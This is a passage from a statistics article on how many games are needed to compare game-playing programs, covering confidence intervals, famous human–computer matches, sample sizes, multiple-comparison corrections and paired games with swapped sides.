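The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. The patched KataGo's 1,000 straight wins against the first adversary put its loss rate below 0.3%, and a later version's 50 straight wins put its rate below 6%. These limits apply only to the opponent each version faced, and both versions lost far more often to adversaries trained later.

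For very short matches, the approximation 3/n is too pessimistic. After five wins, it gives a limit of 60%, while the full formula gives the correct limit of 45%.

Without a lower confidence limit, two perfect records can look alike even when one contains far more evidence. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists the Go program AlphaGo with a 100% win rate against both Crazy Stone and GnuGo, but the lower 95% limit is 97% for Crazy Stone and 44% for GnuGo. For n wins in n games, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), so 44% corresponds to three wins in three games.

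A near-sweep leaves the Elo difference very uncertain even after many games. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The exact confidence interval for its win rate is only about one percentage point wide, but the corresponding Elo difference ranges from about 780 to over 1,700. To get closer results, Silver and colleagues also had AlphaGo give its opponents a handicap.

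### Famous matches between programs and people

Matches against human champions are usually short. The *one-sided p-value* of a match result is the chance that the program would do at least as well as it did if the two players were equally strong. In a match without draws, each game under that assumption is like a fair coin flip, so the p-value is 1/32 for a 5–0 win and 6/32 for a 4–1 win.

In May 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the machine, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the last, and the other three were draws. The 3½–2½ result, which IBM calls a "resounding victory", is almost no statistical evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. There were three decisive games, and an equal player would win at least two of them half the time. If Kasparov had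 won the last game, he would have won the match by the same score. He had also beaten Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but the two matches can't simply be added together, because IBM improved the program's evaluation of positions and its endgame databases between them.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo played five formal and five informal games against Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in October 2015, with one of each per day. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. Each player had an hour plus three 30-second periods in the formal games, and only the three 30-second periods in the informal games.

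AlphaGo's 5–0 result has a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%. A tester who would have reported a sweep by either side has to double this to 6.3%, so no five-game match can be significant in a two-sided test at the customary 5% level. The exact 95% interval for AlphaGo's win rate runs from 48% to 100%. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 55%, equivalent to a lead of 34 Elo.

The informal games slightly weaken the evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Over all ten games it won 8–2, and an equal player would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, and Silver and colleagues published all ten results. Picking the better half afterwards and reporting only that would have been a serious fault. Both of AlphaGo's losses came in the faster informal games, but this is weak evidence that it was better at the slower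 speed. If two losses fall at random among ten games, both land in the informal five 22% of the time.

To rate AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues pooled all ten games and ignored the difference in time limits. Hundreds of games between programs determined the programs' relative ratings, but only these ten linked those ratings to the human scale. Taken alone, AlphaGo's eight wins in the ten games convert to a lead of 241 Elo, with an exact interval from −39 to +635.

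In March 2016, AlphaGo won a five-game match against Lee Sedol 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) calls Lee the best Go player of the previous decade. A player equal to Lee would do at least this well in 6/32 of such matches, or 19%. Hassabis writes that the fifth game was close until the very end. If Lee had won it, the score would have been 3–2, and an equal player would do at least that well half the time.

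The longest of these matches was in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their program Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. They chose a fairly long match partly because good Stratego play is heavily randomised, so the weaker player wins more often than in chess. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, for a score of 85%. The researchers give a one-sided p-value below 0.00026. This is the chance, 17 in 65,536, of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games if each were a coin flip.

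| Match | Wins–draws–losses | Score | One-sided p-value | Exact 95% interval, decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue – Kasparov, 1997 | 2–3–1 | 58% | 50% | 9% to 99% |
| AlphaGo – Fan Hui, formal | 5–0–0 | 100% | 3.1% | 48% to 100% |
| AlphaGo – Fan Hui, all games | 8–0–2 | 80% | 5.5% | 44% to 97% |
| AlphaGo – Lee Sedol | 4–0–1 | 80% | 19% | 28% to 99% |
| Ataraxos – Niemeijer | 15–4–1 | 85% | 0.026% | 70% to 99.8% |

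Of these results, only Ataraxos's is strong evidence by itself that the program was the better player, and it is still a rough measure of how much better. Counting draws, the normal interval for its score runs from about 73% to 97%, or from 170 to over 600 Elo. The program Obscuro also scored 85%, but over 1,000 games, against the previous best program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* reports 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses in that match. With that many games, the interval narrows to between 83% and 87%.

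Fifty games can be too few to show which player is stronger. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program for this real-time strategy game beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is conclusive, with an exact interval for the win rate of 68% to 79%. The second is borderline, because the exact interval starts at 49% and the Wilson interval at 50.1%, so the choice of formula decides whether the interval includes an even match.

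### Reading a match with prior evidence

These calculations treat a match in isolation, but observers usually know something about the players beforehand. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, it had beaten nearly every program it had met, as well as a professional player. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The observer states before the match how plausible each possible win rate is (the *prior*), then uses the match result to revise those plausibilities (the *posterior*).

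The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior for win rates. It behaves like a record of a wins and b losses from imaginary earlier games, with an average of a/(a + b). After W real wins and L real losses, the posterior is Beta(a + W, b + L). With Beta(1, 1), every win rate is equally plausible at the start. Álvaro Begué proposed this prior in Farina's thread, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for small samples.

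Suppose one observer of the Lee Sedol match starts with Beta(1, 1) and a sceptic starts with Beta(2, 8), and so expects AlphaGo to win about one game in five. The sceptic's view was fairly reasonable, since Lee himself, after seeing the games against Fan Hui, thought he could give AlphaGo a head start of one or two stones. Both observers then see AlphaGo win 4–1.

| Observer | Expected win rate, before → after | Chance that AlphaGo is stronger, before → after |
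|---|---|---|
| No opinion, Beta(1, 1) | 50% → 71% | 50% → 89% |
| Sceptic, Beta(2, 8) | 20% → 40% | 2% → 21% |

The five games change both observers' estimates a lot, but while the first is now fairly confident that AlphaGo is stronger, the sceptic still thinks that Lee probably is. A 40–10 result, with the same 80% win rate, would have made both more than 99% sure that AlphaGo is stronger. The reply is right that a short match can be persuasive when earlier evidence points the same way. But it doesn't help much when people disagree about the earlier evidence, because five games are too few to override a firm prior.

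Around the end of 2016, a newer version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals. By the rule of three, this puts its loss rate against such opponents below about 5%. But that version was stronger than the one Lee faced in March 2016, so we can't tell from these games how a longer match against Lee would have ended.

### Human opponents

All the p-values and intervals above assume the games are independent repetitions of the same contest. That is reasonable for two frozen programs that start from varied positions, but it is a poor assumption for people, who get tired, lose confidence and learn from one game to the next. If Fan Hui was out of form that week, it affected all ten of his games, and the intervals do not account for that.

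Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that their games were far from independent, and offer the p-value only as what the test would have given if they had been. To reduce the human's disadvantages, they spread the 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare, and told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. They also paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Learning during the match should therefore have helped Niemeijer and lowered Ataraxos's score, which makes the 85% more impressive. But 20 games may be too few for a person to find a weakness like the one in KataGo, which a Go expert exploited only after studying an adversary's games.

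Games against volunteers on the internet also require judgments about which games to count, which matches between programs rarely do. Obscuro's developers had it play 117 games against people of varying skill and excluded 17, for reasons such as lost connections, opponents who left early and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Those reasons are sensible, but Obscuro lost only three of the remaining 100 games, so a few different decisions could noticeably change its loss rate.

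A longer match against one person is also weak evidence of how a program would do against other people. Sokota and colleagues played four series of 50 games in a smaller variant of Stratego, but these involved only three human players. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also played anyone who wanted a game and won 38 out of 40. These opponents were presumably weaker on average than Niemeijer, but their styles were more varied, so the result makes it less likely that Ataraxos had merely found a weakness in one champion's play.

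A tester who doubts a result between two programs can load the same versions and play another thousand games. The May 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue can't be repeated this way, because a human player changes over time and IBM retired Deep Blue after it won.

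## How many games a comparison needs

The number of games a comparison needs depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect, how much results vary from game to game, and how often the tester can tolerate a wrong verdict. The tester's time and computers limit how many games can be played.

### The sample size for a single match

Suppose program A's true score against the baseline is 50% + δ. If the score of a single game has variance σ², the standard error of the average score after n games is σ/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester declares a difference when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

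A's observed score varies around 50% + δ from match to match, and in 80% of matches it is higher than 50% + δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to lie exactly on the threshold:

δ − 0.84 · σ/√n = 1.96 · σ/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² = 7.84 · σ²/δ²

When two programs are about equally strong and never draw, σ² is ¼ and the formula simplifies to n ≈ 1.96/δ². An advantage of 50 Elo means an expected score of 57.15%, so δ is 0.0715 and the match needs about 380 games.

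| Elo difference | Expected score | Games, no draws | Games, 60% draws and the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 40 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 150 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 950 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 15,000 |

Because the formula divides by δ², detecting half the difference takes four times as many games. Without draws, detecting a difference of 2 Elo takes about 240,000 games, and detecting a difference of 1 Elo takes nearly a million.

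The tester has to choose δ before the match, and it is safer to choose the smallest difference that would matter. If a developer hopes for a 50 Elo gain and plans 380 games, but the true gain is 20 Elo, the match has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes a third more games. A tester who only wants to know whether A is better, and not whether it is worse, can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and play about a fifth fewer games.

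These numbers explain why engine developers need so much computing power. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which would show up in about 500 games without draws. But if that gain were the sum of 22 changes worth 2 Elo each, a developer who tested every change separately would need 240,000 games for each one. (Tests that stop early when the evidence is clear can reduce this a lot.)

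### Draws can help or hurt

In the last column of the table, draws reduce the variance of one game from 0.25 to 0.10, so the match needs 60% fewer games. The 60% figure holds only if the score stays the same, and draws often change the score.

Suppose A wins 57.15% of its games and loses the rest. At a slower time limit, suppose 60% of the games are draws and A still wins 57.15% of the decisive ones. Its score falls to 52.9%, so δ falls from 0.0715 to 0.0286, equivalent to a drop from 50 Elo to 20. The match now needs 960 games instead of 380. In general, a draw rate of d multiplies the number of games needed by 1 − d if the score is unchanged, and by 1/(1 − d) if the split of the decisive games is unchanged.

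According to Stockfish's FAQ, top chess engines of similar strength draw almost all their games from balanced openings, especially at slower time limits, and measuring their Elo differences accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games. The FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win with a small Elo difference. The score is 58.5%, or 60 Elo. An equal player would win at least 19 of 21 decisive games only about once in 9,000 matches. Without draws, a score of 58.5% in 100 games would not be significant at the 5% level.

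One way to get fewer draws and larger Elo differences is to start the games from positions that clearly favour one side. The Elo difference then depends on the choice of openings, so it isn't comparable with one from balanced openings.

In the sample-size formula, n depends only on the ratio δ/σ, which makes this ratio a more stable measure. In the example with 79 draws, it is 0.40, the same as for a score of 68.5% without draws. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, which documents the project's testing system, describes a scale of this kind called *normalized Elo*. The developers use normalized Elo to state the differences they want to detect, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the opening book.

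### Measuring a difference and detecting it

Some testers choose the number of games based on a target margin of error instead of power. In *Do You really need 1000s of games for testing?*, Laskos estimated that a 95% margin of ±3 Elo takes 25,000 to 35,000 games if 30% to 50% of them are draws. The margin formula he gave in Farina's thread yields a similar range of 27,000 to 38,000.

A margin of ±3 Elo isn't enough to detect a difference of 3 Elo reliably. If the true difference equals the margin, the observed difference will be smaller than the margin in half of all matches, and the test will miss it. To detect it 80% of the time (80% power), the tester needs about twice as many games.

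With 40% draws, an engine's rating should typically move by about 18 Elo between its 200th game and its 2,000th. Laskos was replying to a forum member who felt that the change is usually no more than 5 Elo. Changes that small will happen, but they aren't typical. The member also argued that 200 games already contain some 20,000 moves, but the moves in a game all lead to a single result, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

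Next Chess Move plays each development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against a fixed baseline, Stockfish 14 (*Dev Builds » 20260519-1638*, 2026). If 60% of games were draws, 20,000 games would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 4 Elo. So the test can track the engine's progress over months, but it can't reliably show whether the latest small change helped.

### Comparing two programs through a baseline

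The sample-size formula applies to a direct match. If programs A and B instead play separate matches against the same baseline, each needs twice as many games as the direct match, so the comparison takes four times as many. For a 50 Elo difference without draws, that is about 1,540 games instead of 380. A direct match is therefore better for comparing two versions, but a common baseline makes more sense for comparing many versions.

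Small separate matches can produce large false differences. *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a forum report on engine matches, lists scores of 34% and 46% against two builds of the engine Caissa, and 76% and 64% against two builds of Berserk. The two builds of each engine differ only in the processor instructions they use and should be equally strong. The report correctly attributes the 12-point gaps to noise in 40-game samples, since the standard error of such a difference is 8 to 11 points, depending on the draw rate. It also suggests a second look at Velvet, where the score rose from 55% against version 7.2.0 to 66% against version 7.3.0, although that rise is smaller than the two gaps it attributes to chance.

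Short matches are enough to detect large differences in strength. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated chess engines written by AI coding agents, using at most 30 games per pair. Its formula gives a standard error of 63 Elo for an even 30-game match. Without draws, 30 games give 80% power only for differences of about 190 Elo or more, so a match of this length can separate a weak engine from a decent one but can't rank two decent ones.

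### The Hoeffding bound of 356 games

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* arrives at a similar number for 50 Elo by a different method. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, can be more than ε away from its true value:

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With ε = 0.072, the lead in win rate that corresponds to 50 Elo, and a limit of 5%, the inequality gives n = ln(40)/(2 · 0.072²), or 356 games. This is close to the 380 in the table only by coincidence, because the two calculations guarantee different things.

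The bound guarantees that in at least 95% of matches of 356 games, the observed win rate will be within 7.2 points of the true one. It holds for any true win rate and does not assume a bell curve, but it is conservative. In an even match without draws, the chance of an error that large is about 0.7%, and 185 games would be enough to keep that chance to 5%.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a 50 Elo difference. If the tester plays 356 games and declares a difference only when the observed win rate is more than 7.2 points from 50%, equal programs will produce a false positive at most 5% of the time. But a program that is truly 50 Elo stronger wins 57.2% of its games on average, so it will pass the threshold in only about half of all matches. To guarantee 80% power as well with Hoeffding's inequality alone, the tester would need about 1,000 games. With the usual threshold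 of 1.96 standard errors, 356 games give about 77% power.

The audit had far fewer games per pairing. Seven language models formed 28 pairings, including each model against itself, and each pairing played 10 to 18 games of each type, for a total of 1,855. If there are no draws, a model has to win 9 of 10 games, or 14 of 18, for a significant result in a two-sided test. The researchers, Pechon-Elkins and Chun, sensibly make no claims about individual pairings.

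The paper relies instead on ratings that combine each model's results against all its opponents. It cites the Hoeffding bound as certifying the precision of these combined win rates. But each rating is based on about 100 games, and for that many the bound only puts the average win rate within 14 percentage points of its true value, or nearly 100 Elo.

Their *bootstrap* is more informative. They drew a new set of games at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the ratings, and did this 1,000 times. The ratings' standard deviations ranged from 9 to 80 Elo, with a median of 40. A typical rating is therefore uncertain by almost 80 Elo either way, and the difference between two such ratings by about 110 if their errors are independent.

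More games would have been affordable, since the whole experiment cost about $80, or roughly four cents per game. At that price, 380 games for each of the 21 pairings of different models would cost about $350 per type of game. Other games cost far more, and poker between language models can be especially expensive.

### Picking the best of many

Finding the best of ten candidates takes many more games than comparing two that differ clearly. The best candidate has to outscore even the luckiest of the other nine, and the strongest candidates are often close together. Suppose ten true win rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best is then only about 1.6 points ahead of the second best. If each plays 290 games and wins about 45% of them, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is 4.1 points, more than twice that gap.

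Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with chess openings in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. They had Stockfish 15.1 play 17,400 games against itself at three reduced strength settings, labelled 1320, 2000 and 2500. In half of the games, they forced one of ten first moves for White. In the other half, White began with 1.e4 (the king's pawn moves two squares) and they forced one of ten replies for Black. This gave 290 games per opening at each setting. They measured win rate rather than score because the main experiment hadn't recorded draws for each opening.

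For White, 1.e4 had the highest win rate at the lowest strength setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest. But the statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings changed with strength, and two of the six leads (three for White and three for Black) were by a single game.

Flick and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew the true win rates. With 290 games per opening and a 3-point spread, the opening with the best observed result was truly the best in about 44% of simulations, compared with 10% for an opening picked at random.

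| Spread of true win rates (standard deviation) | Leader truly best after 290 games each | Games per opening for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33% | about 10,000 |
| 3 points | 44% | about 5,000 |
| 4 points | 52% | not stated |

Ranking ten openings at 5,000 games each would take 50,000 games per setting for one colour alone. The real spread may also be smaller than 3 points. The researchers estimated it at 1.8 to 3.0 points for White's first moves and 0 to 1.3 for Black's replies, so the 44% is probably too optimistic for most of their rankings.

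Even with 20,000 games per opening, the top-scoring opening was not actually the best in 7% to 15% of simulations. Those mistakes matter less because, with that many games, the opening wrongly chosen is usually almost as good as the best. Choosing a shortlist takes far fewer games than choosing a single winner. With a 3-point spread and only 290 games per opening, the best opening was among the top three in 78% of simulations.

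Naming the right leader 80% of the time takes fewer games than showing that the leader is better than the runner-up. For a gap of 1.6 percentage points, a two-sided test with 80% power would need about 15,000 games for each of the two openings.

To check that their methods could find a large difference, the researchers also used Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. With perfect play, the first player wins only by starting in the centre. Even with a very weak program playing both sides, the first player won 63.1% of 290 games after starting there, compared with between 32.1% and 45.2% for the other columns. So 290 games per column were plenty to detect a difference this large. Ten games per column were too few, because the data came from 29 runs of that size, and the centre had the highest score, or shared it, in only 20 of them.

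The runs also show how much 100-game results vary when nothing changes. At the lowest chess setting, White won from 42 to 68 games out of 100. The standard deviation across runs was 5.6 points, close to the 5.0 that the formula for independent games predicts. None of the nine checks of this kind found significantly more variation than predicted. This supports using the usual formulas for frozen programs, at least when the games vary as they did here.

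### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten openings make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and a tester compares every pair at the 5% level, about two comparisons will look significant by luck. The openings with the highest and lowest win rates are the most likely to look different. In the simulations with ten equal openings, those two rates were typically about 9 points apart. With 290 games per opening, any gap above 8.1 points counts as significant, so testing only those two openings would give a false positive more than half the time.

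The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product that isn't below 5%.

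Flick and colleagues ran six tests of whether the ten openings differed, one for each colour at each of three settings. The smallest p-value was 0.029, for White at the highest setting. That would be significant if it were the only test, but the Holm correction multiplies it by six, giving 0.174, which is not significant.

A tester can also look up the stricter threshold in a table. With five matches of 100 games each, the Bonferroni correction requires the 1% level. For 100 games at that level, *table for detecting significant difference between two engines* (Ciarrochi, 2006) lists a score of 60%.

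Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In one set of simulations, Flick and colleagues gave a single opening a 12-point effect that appeared only at the highest strength setting. An uncorrected test found it 75% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction for ten openings reduced this to about 44%. To keep 80% power with ten comparisons, a tester needs about 70% more games. The researchers' plan for a follow-up study shows a similar increase, with about 1,215 games per opening and setting to detect an 8-point effect at the 5% level and about 2,060 at the 0.5% level.

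Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't remove the exaggeration that comes from picking out the largest of many results. In an experiment with longer opening sequences, two of 42 comparisons remained significant after the Holm correction, with differences of 13.7 and 13.3 points. There is probably a real difference in both cases, but the researchers expect these estimates to be too large.

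### A finding that new games did not confirm

The move 1.d3, which moves the queen's pawn one square, had the worst record of White's ten first moves. White won 40.0% of the 870 games that began with it, compared with 46.9% of games that began with the other nine. The difference was significant (p < 0.001) and remained so after a correction for picking the weakest of ten moves.

Before playing any new games, the researchers wrote down their prediction that 1.d3 would do worse again and the test they would use. They then collected 2,700 games, 270 of them with 1.d3. It won 37.4%, and the other moves won 40.0%. The difference had shrunk from about 7 percentage points to under 3, and the one-sided p-value was 0.208, so the new games didn't confirm the finding.

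The new games didn't refute the first result either. The *odds ratio* is the odds of winning with 1.d3 divided by the odds of winning with another move, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The first experiment gave 0.75, and the new games gave 0.90 with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.16, which includes both 1 and 0.75. If the true difference was as large as it first appeared, the new test had about a 70% chance of detecting it. For a true difference of 3 points, the chance was only 24%. Most plausibly, 1.d3 is slightly worse than the other moves for this weakened Stockfish, but by less than the first experiment suggested.

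An interval that includes zero doesn't show that 1.d3 is as good as the others, since any short enough match produces one. If two programs split 100 games evenly without draws, the 95% interval runs from about −69 to +69 Elo, so one of them could easily be 50 Elo stronger.

To show that two programs are practically equal, the tester should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then play until the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. If the range is ±10 Elo and no games are drawn, two truly equal programs need about 12,700 games for an 80% chance of passing this test, a third more than it takes to detect a difference of 10 Elo.

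An interval that includes zero can still rule out a large benefit. Flick and colleagues also picked the best-scoring replies for Black from a survey of 6,960 games, then tested them in new games against letting Stockfish 19 choose freely. The chosen replies scored 3.3 points lower against a weaker White (interval −7.4 to +0.7) and 3.9 points lower against an equal one (−8.7 to +0.8). The researchers correctly conclude that the experiment shows neither benefit nor harm, but the intervals make a benefit of more than one point unlikely.

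### Errors that more games do not remove

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck on a result, but not the errors from a wrong model or a faulty setup. The three Stockfish settings illustrate the problem of a wrong model. The researchers played them directly against each other, alternating colours.

| Match | Games | Wins–draws–losses for the stronger setting | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
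| 2000 against 1320 | 200 | 200–0–0 | 100% | no finite estimate |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 180–15–5 | 93.8% | 470 |
| 2500 against 1320 | 400 | 369–13–18 | 93.9% | 474 |

These results don't fit on one Elo scale. By the rule of three, 200 straight wins put the middle setting at least 730 Elo above the lowest. The second match put the highest setting 470 Elo above the middle one, so the highest should lead the lowest by at least 1,200 Elo. With that lead it should concede less than half a point in 400 games, but it conceded 24½.

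All 18 losses were unusually long games that ended in checkmate. Stockfish weakens itself partly by choosing some moves at random, so long games may give it more opportunities for a serious mistake, but Flick and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Chance can't plausibly explain the mismatch, and playing another thousand games would only measure it more precisely. A tester who uses these settings as baselines should therefore treat their numbers as labels rather than ratings.

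The setup can affect results as much as the players do. The researchers repeated the main experiment with the same Stockfish version, nominal settings and limit of 10 milliseconds per move, but on a faster computer and with a newly written program to run the games. At the lowest setting, the draw rate rose from 1.1% to 18.8%, White's win rate fell from 51.0% to 43.0%, and Black's fell from 44.2% to 35.7%. At the middle setting, the draw rate hardly changed.

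The second experiment had 600 games per setting, too many for luck to explain a rise of almost 18 points. The computer and the program both changed, however, so the results don't show which caused the rise. The differences between openings showed no reliable change, but with only 30 games per opening and setting, a real change could easily have gone undetected. It is therefore safer to compare win rates within one setup than across two.

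Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a more basic error in their own data. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning before giving a move. When that happened, the software silently recorded a fixed move. In a bluffing game, this affected 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. Wins against these two models raised the other models' ratings in that game by 43 to 176 Elo, which in most cases is probably more than the error from luck. Playing ten times as many games would have narrowed the intervals around the ratings without correcting this error.

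## Paired games: the same start with sides swapped

If one program always has the better side, playing more games doesn't correct the result. To fix this, the programs play every start twice and swap sides for the second game. The two games, called a *game pair*, share an opening position, a deal or a random seed (a number that fixes the shuffles and dice rolls), so each program gets the good side once and the bad side once. Duplicate bridge uses the same idea for human players.

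### Removing bias and reducing variance

Swapping sides removes the advantage of the better side from the score. If White scores 55% between two equal programs, the one that always has White appears to be 35 Elo stronger. This works as long as each program plays each side equally often, even if the games don't come in pairs from the same start.

Using the same start for both games can also reduce the variance. Let X₁ and X₂ be A's results in the two games of a pair, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. A negative ρ means that a good result in one game tends to go with a bad result in the other. The average of the two results has this variance:

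Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

A match of n games contains n/2 pairs. If the pairs are independent of one another, dividing by n/2 gives the variance of the match score:

variance of the score = σ²(1 + ρ)/n

If a program's score in a single game has variance σ², its mean score over n unpaired games has variance σ²/n. With pairing, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the program's scores in the two games of a pair. For the same precision, a match needs half as many games if ρ is −0.5 and the same number if ρ is 0.

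The correlation is negative when starts favour one side. Suppose two equal programs play from a start where the favoured side scores ½ + b on average and the other side ½ − b. In one game of the pair, A's expected result is b above its overall average, and in the other it is b below. If nothing else links the two games, their covariance is −b², averaged over all starts, and therefore:

σ²(1 + ρ) = σ² − (average of b²)

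If every start gave one side a 90% chance of winning, with no draws, b would be 0.4 and the variance per game would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

A tester who alternates colours but uses a new opening for every game gets part of this benefit. Alternating cancels White's average advantage, but not the differences between openings.

The correlation can also be positive. If A plays a certain opening much better than its opponent does, from either side, it will tend to win both games. Two games from that opening then contain less information than two games from different openings, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

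Correlation has the opposite effect when two programs play separate matches against the same baseline instead of each other. The tester subtracts one result from the other, so a positive correlation reduces the variance of the difference. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows this for computer simulations in general. In a simulated economy, Sharma compared two tax policies on the same 22 seeds and estimated that one lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to +0.018, while pairing them by seed gave −0.052 to −0.027. Programs tested separately against a baseline should therefore play from the same starts.

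### How much mirrored seeds save

The saving depends on how strongly the start affects the result. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured this for a range of tabletop games. For each one, they chose 200 random seeds, which fixed the shuffles and dice, and had identical programs play 1,000 games per seed. Games with the same seed still differed because the programs' search method was partly random. If the seed didn't matter, the first player would win about equally often with every seed.

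The researchers used the spread of these win rates to calculate how much the variance would fall if a tester played each seed twice with the sides swapped. If the programs are identical and there are no draws, a seed where the first player wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance per game. This is the earlier formula with b², since p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

| Game | Range of first-player win rates, middle 95% of seeds | Variance per game, single | Variance per game, mirrored | Games saved |
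|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 6 points | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0% |
| Dominion | 27 points | 0.249 | 0.243 | 2% |
| Stratego | 63 points | 0.246 | 0.222 | 10% |
| Love Letter | 87 points | 0.250 | 0.218 | 13% |
| Sushi Go | 67 points | 0.249 | 0.204 | 18% |
| Poker | 99 points | 0.249 | 0.113 | 55% |

Dots and Boxes has no chance element, so a seed changes nothing. In poker, the first player won almost every game with some seeds and almost none with others. The version tested is extreme, however. Each player starts with 50 chips and the big blind is 10, so a single hand often decides the game. (Poker played for many hands with deep stacks is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

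Dominion is a card game in which players buy cards for their own decks and reshuffle them many times. The first shuffle accounts for most of the seed's effect, probably because the players have bought different cards by the later shuffles, so the same seed no longer gives them the same luck.

One of the poker figures seems to be wrong. Goodman and colleagues report that pairing narrows the 95% interval after 1,000 games of poker from 6.2 points to 3.5. But a variance of 0.113 implies a width of 2 · 1.96 · √(0.113/1000), or 4.2 points. A width of 3.5 would need a variance of about 0.080. The widths for the other games in the table match their variances, so this is probably a misprint. With a width of 4.2 points, pairing narrows the poker interval by a third, not by almost half as the researchers write.

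Goodman and colleagues describe the savings as upper bounds. Each seed's win rate is an estimate, so chance makes the seeds look slightly more different than they are. The assumption that the programs are identical is probably a bigger limitation. A much stronger program will win even from many bad starts, so the start has less influence on the result.

The number of games that pairing saves also depends on how well the programs play. When the researchers varied the thinking time from 2 to 250 milliseconds per decision, the seed mattered more in most games as the players got better. Weak players often waste a good hand that strong players would use. Pairing should therefore help more in a match between strong programs than between weak ones.

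The two games have the same luck only if the software keeps the game's random numbers separate from the ones the programs use. If both came from one stream, a program that searched a little longer would use up more numbers and change the next card. Goodman and colleagues used separate seeds for this reason.

They needed at least 100,000 games to estimate the spread for one game, and they note that using those games in the match itself would be more efficient. A tester can estimate the variance directly from the results of the pairs, without knowing the spread.

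### Three results per game or five per pair

Chess developers count results by pair. The *trinomial model* has three possible results per game: loss, draw and win. The *pentanomial model* has five per pair, because a program can take 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from two games. Both models give the same score, but the standard error can differ.

*Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, gives an example in which a new version of an engine played 4,186 games against the old one. The new version won 1,197, drew 1,959 and lost 1,030, for a score of 52.0%. The trinomial formula from earlier gives a variance of 0.1326 per game and a standard error of 0.563 percentage points.

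The same games form 2,093 pairs, with counts [130, 455, 782, 570, 156] from 0 points up to 2. To put pairs and games on the same scale, divide each pair's points by two, which gives averages of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. These averages have a variance of 0.0644, so:

standard error by pairs = √(0.0644/2,093) = 0.555 percentage points

Pairing lowered the variance per game by only 3% here, to 2 · 0.0644, or 0.1287, so ρ is about −0.03.

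Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251117-1300* (2025) lists very different results from a test of a new neural network for Stockfish. The test ran on Fishtest, the Stockfish project's public testing system, which uses deliberately unbalanced openings.

| | Example from the guide | Fishtest, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 4,186 | 126,420 |
| Wins–draws–losses | 1,197–1,959–1,030 | 32,429–62,064–31,927 |
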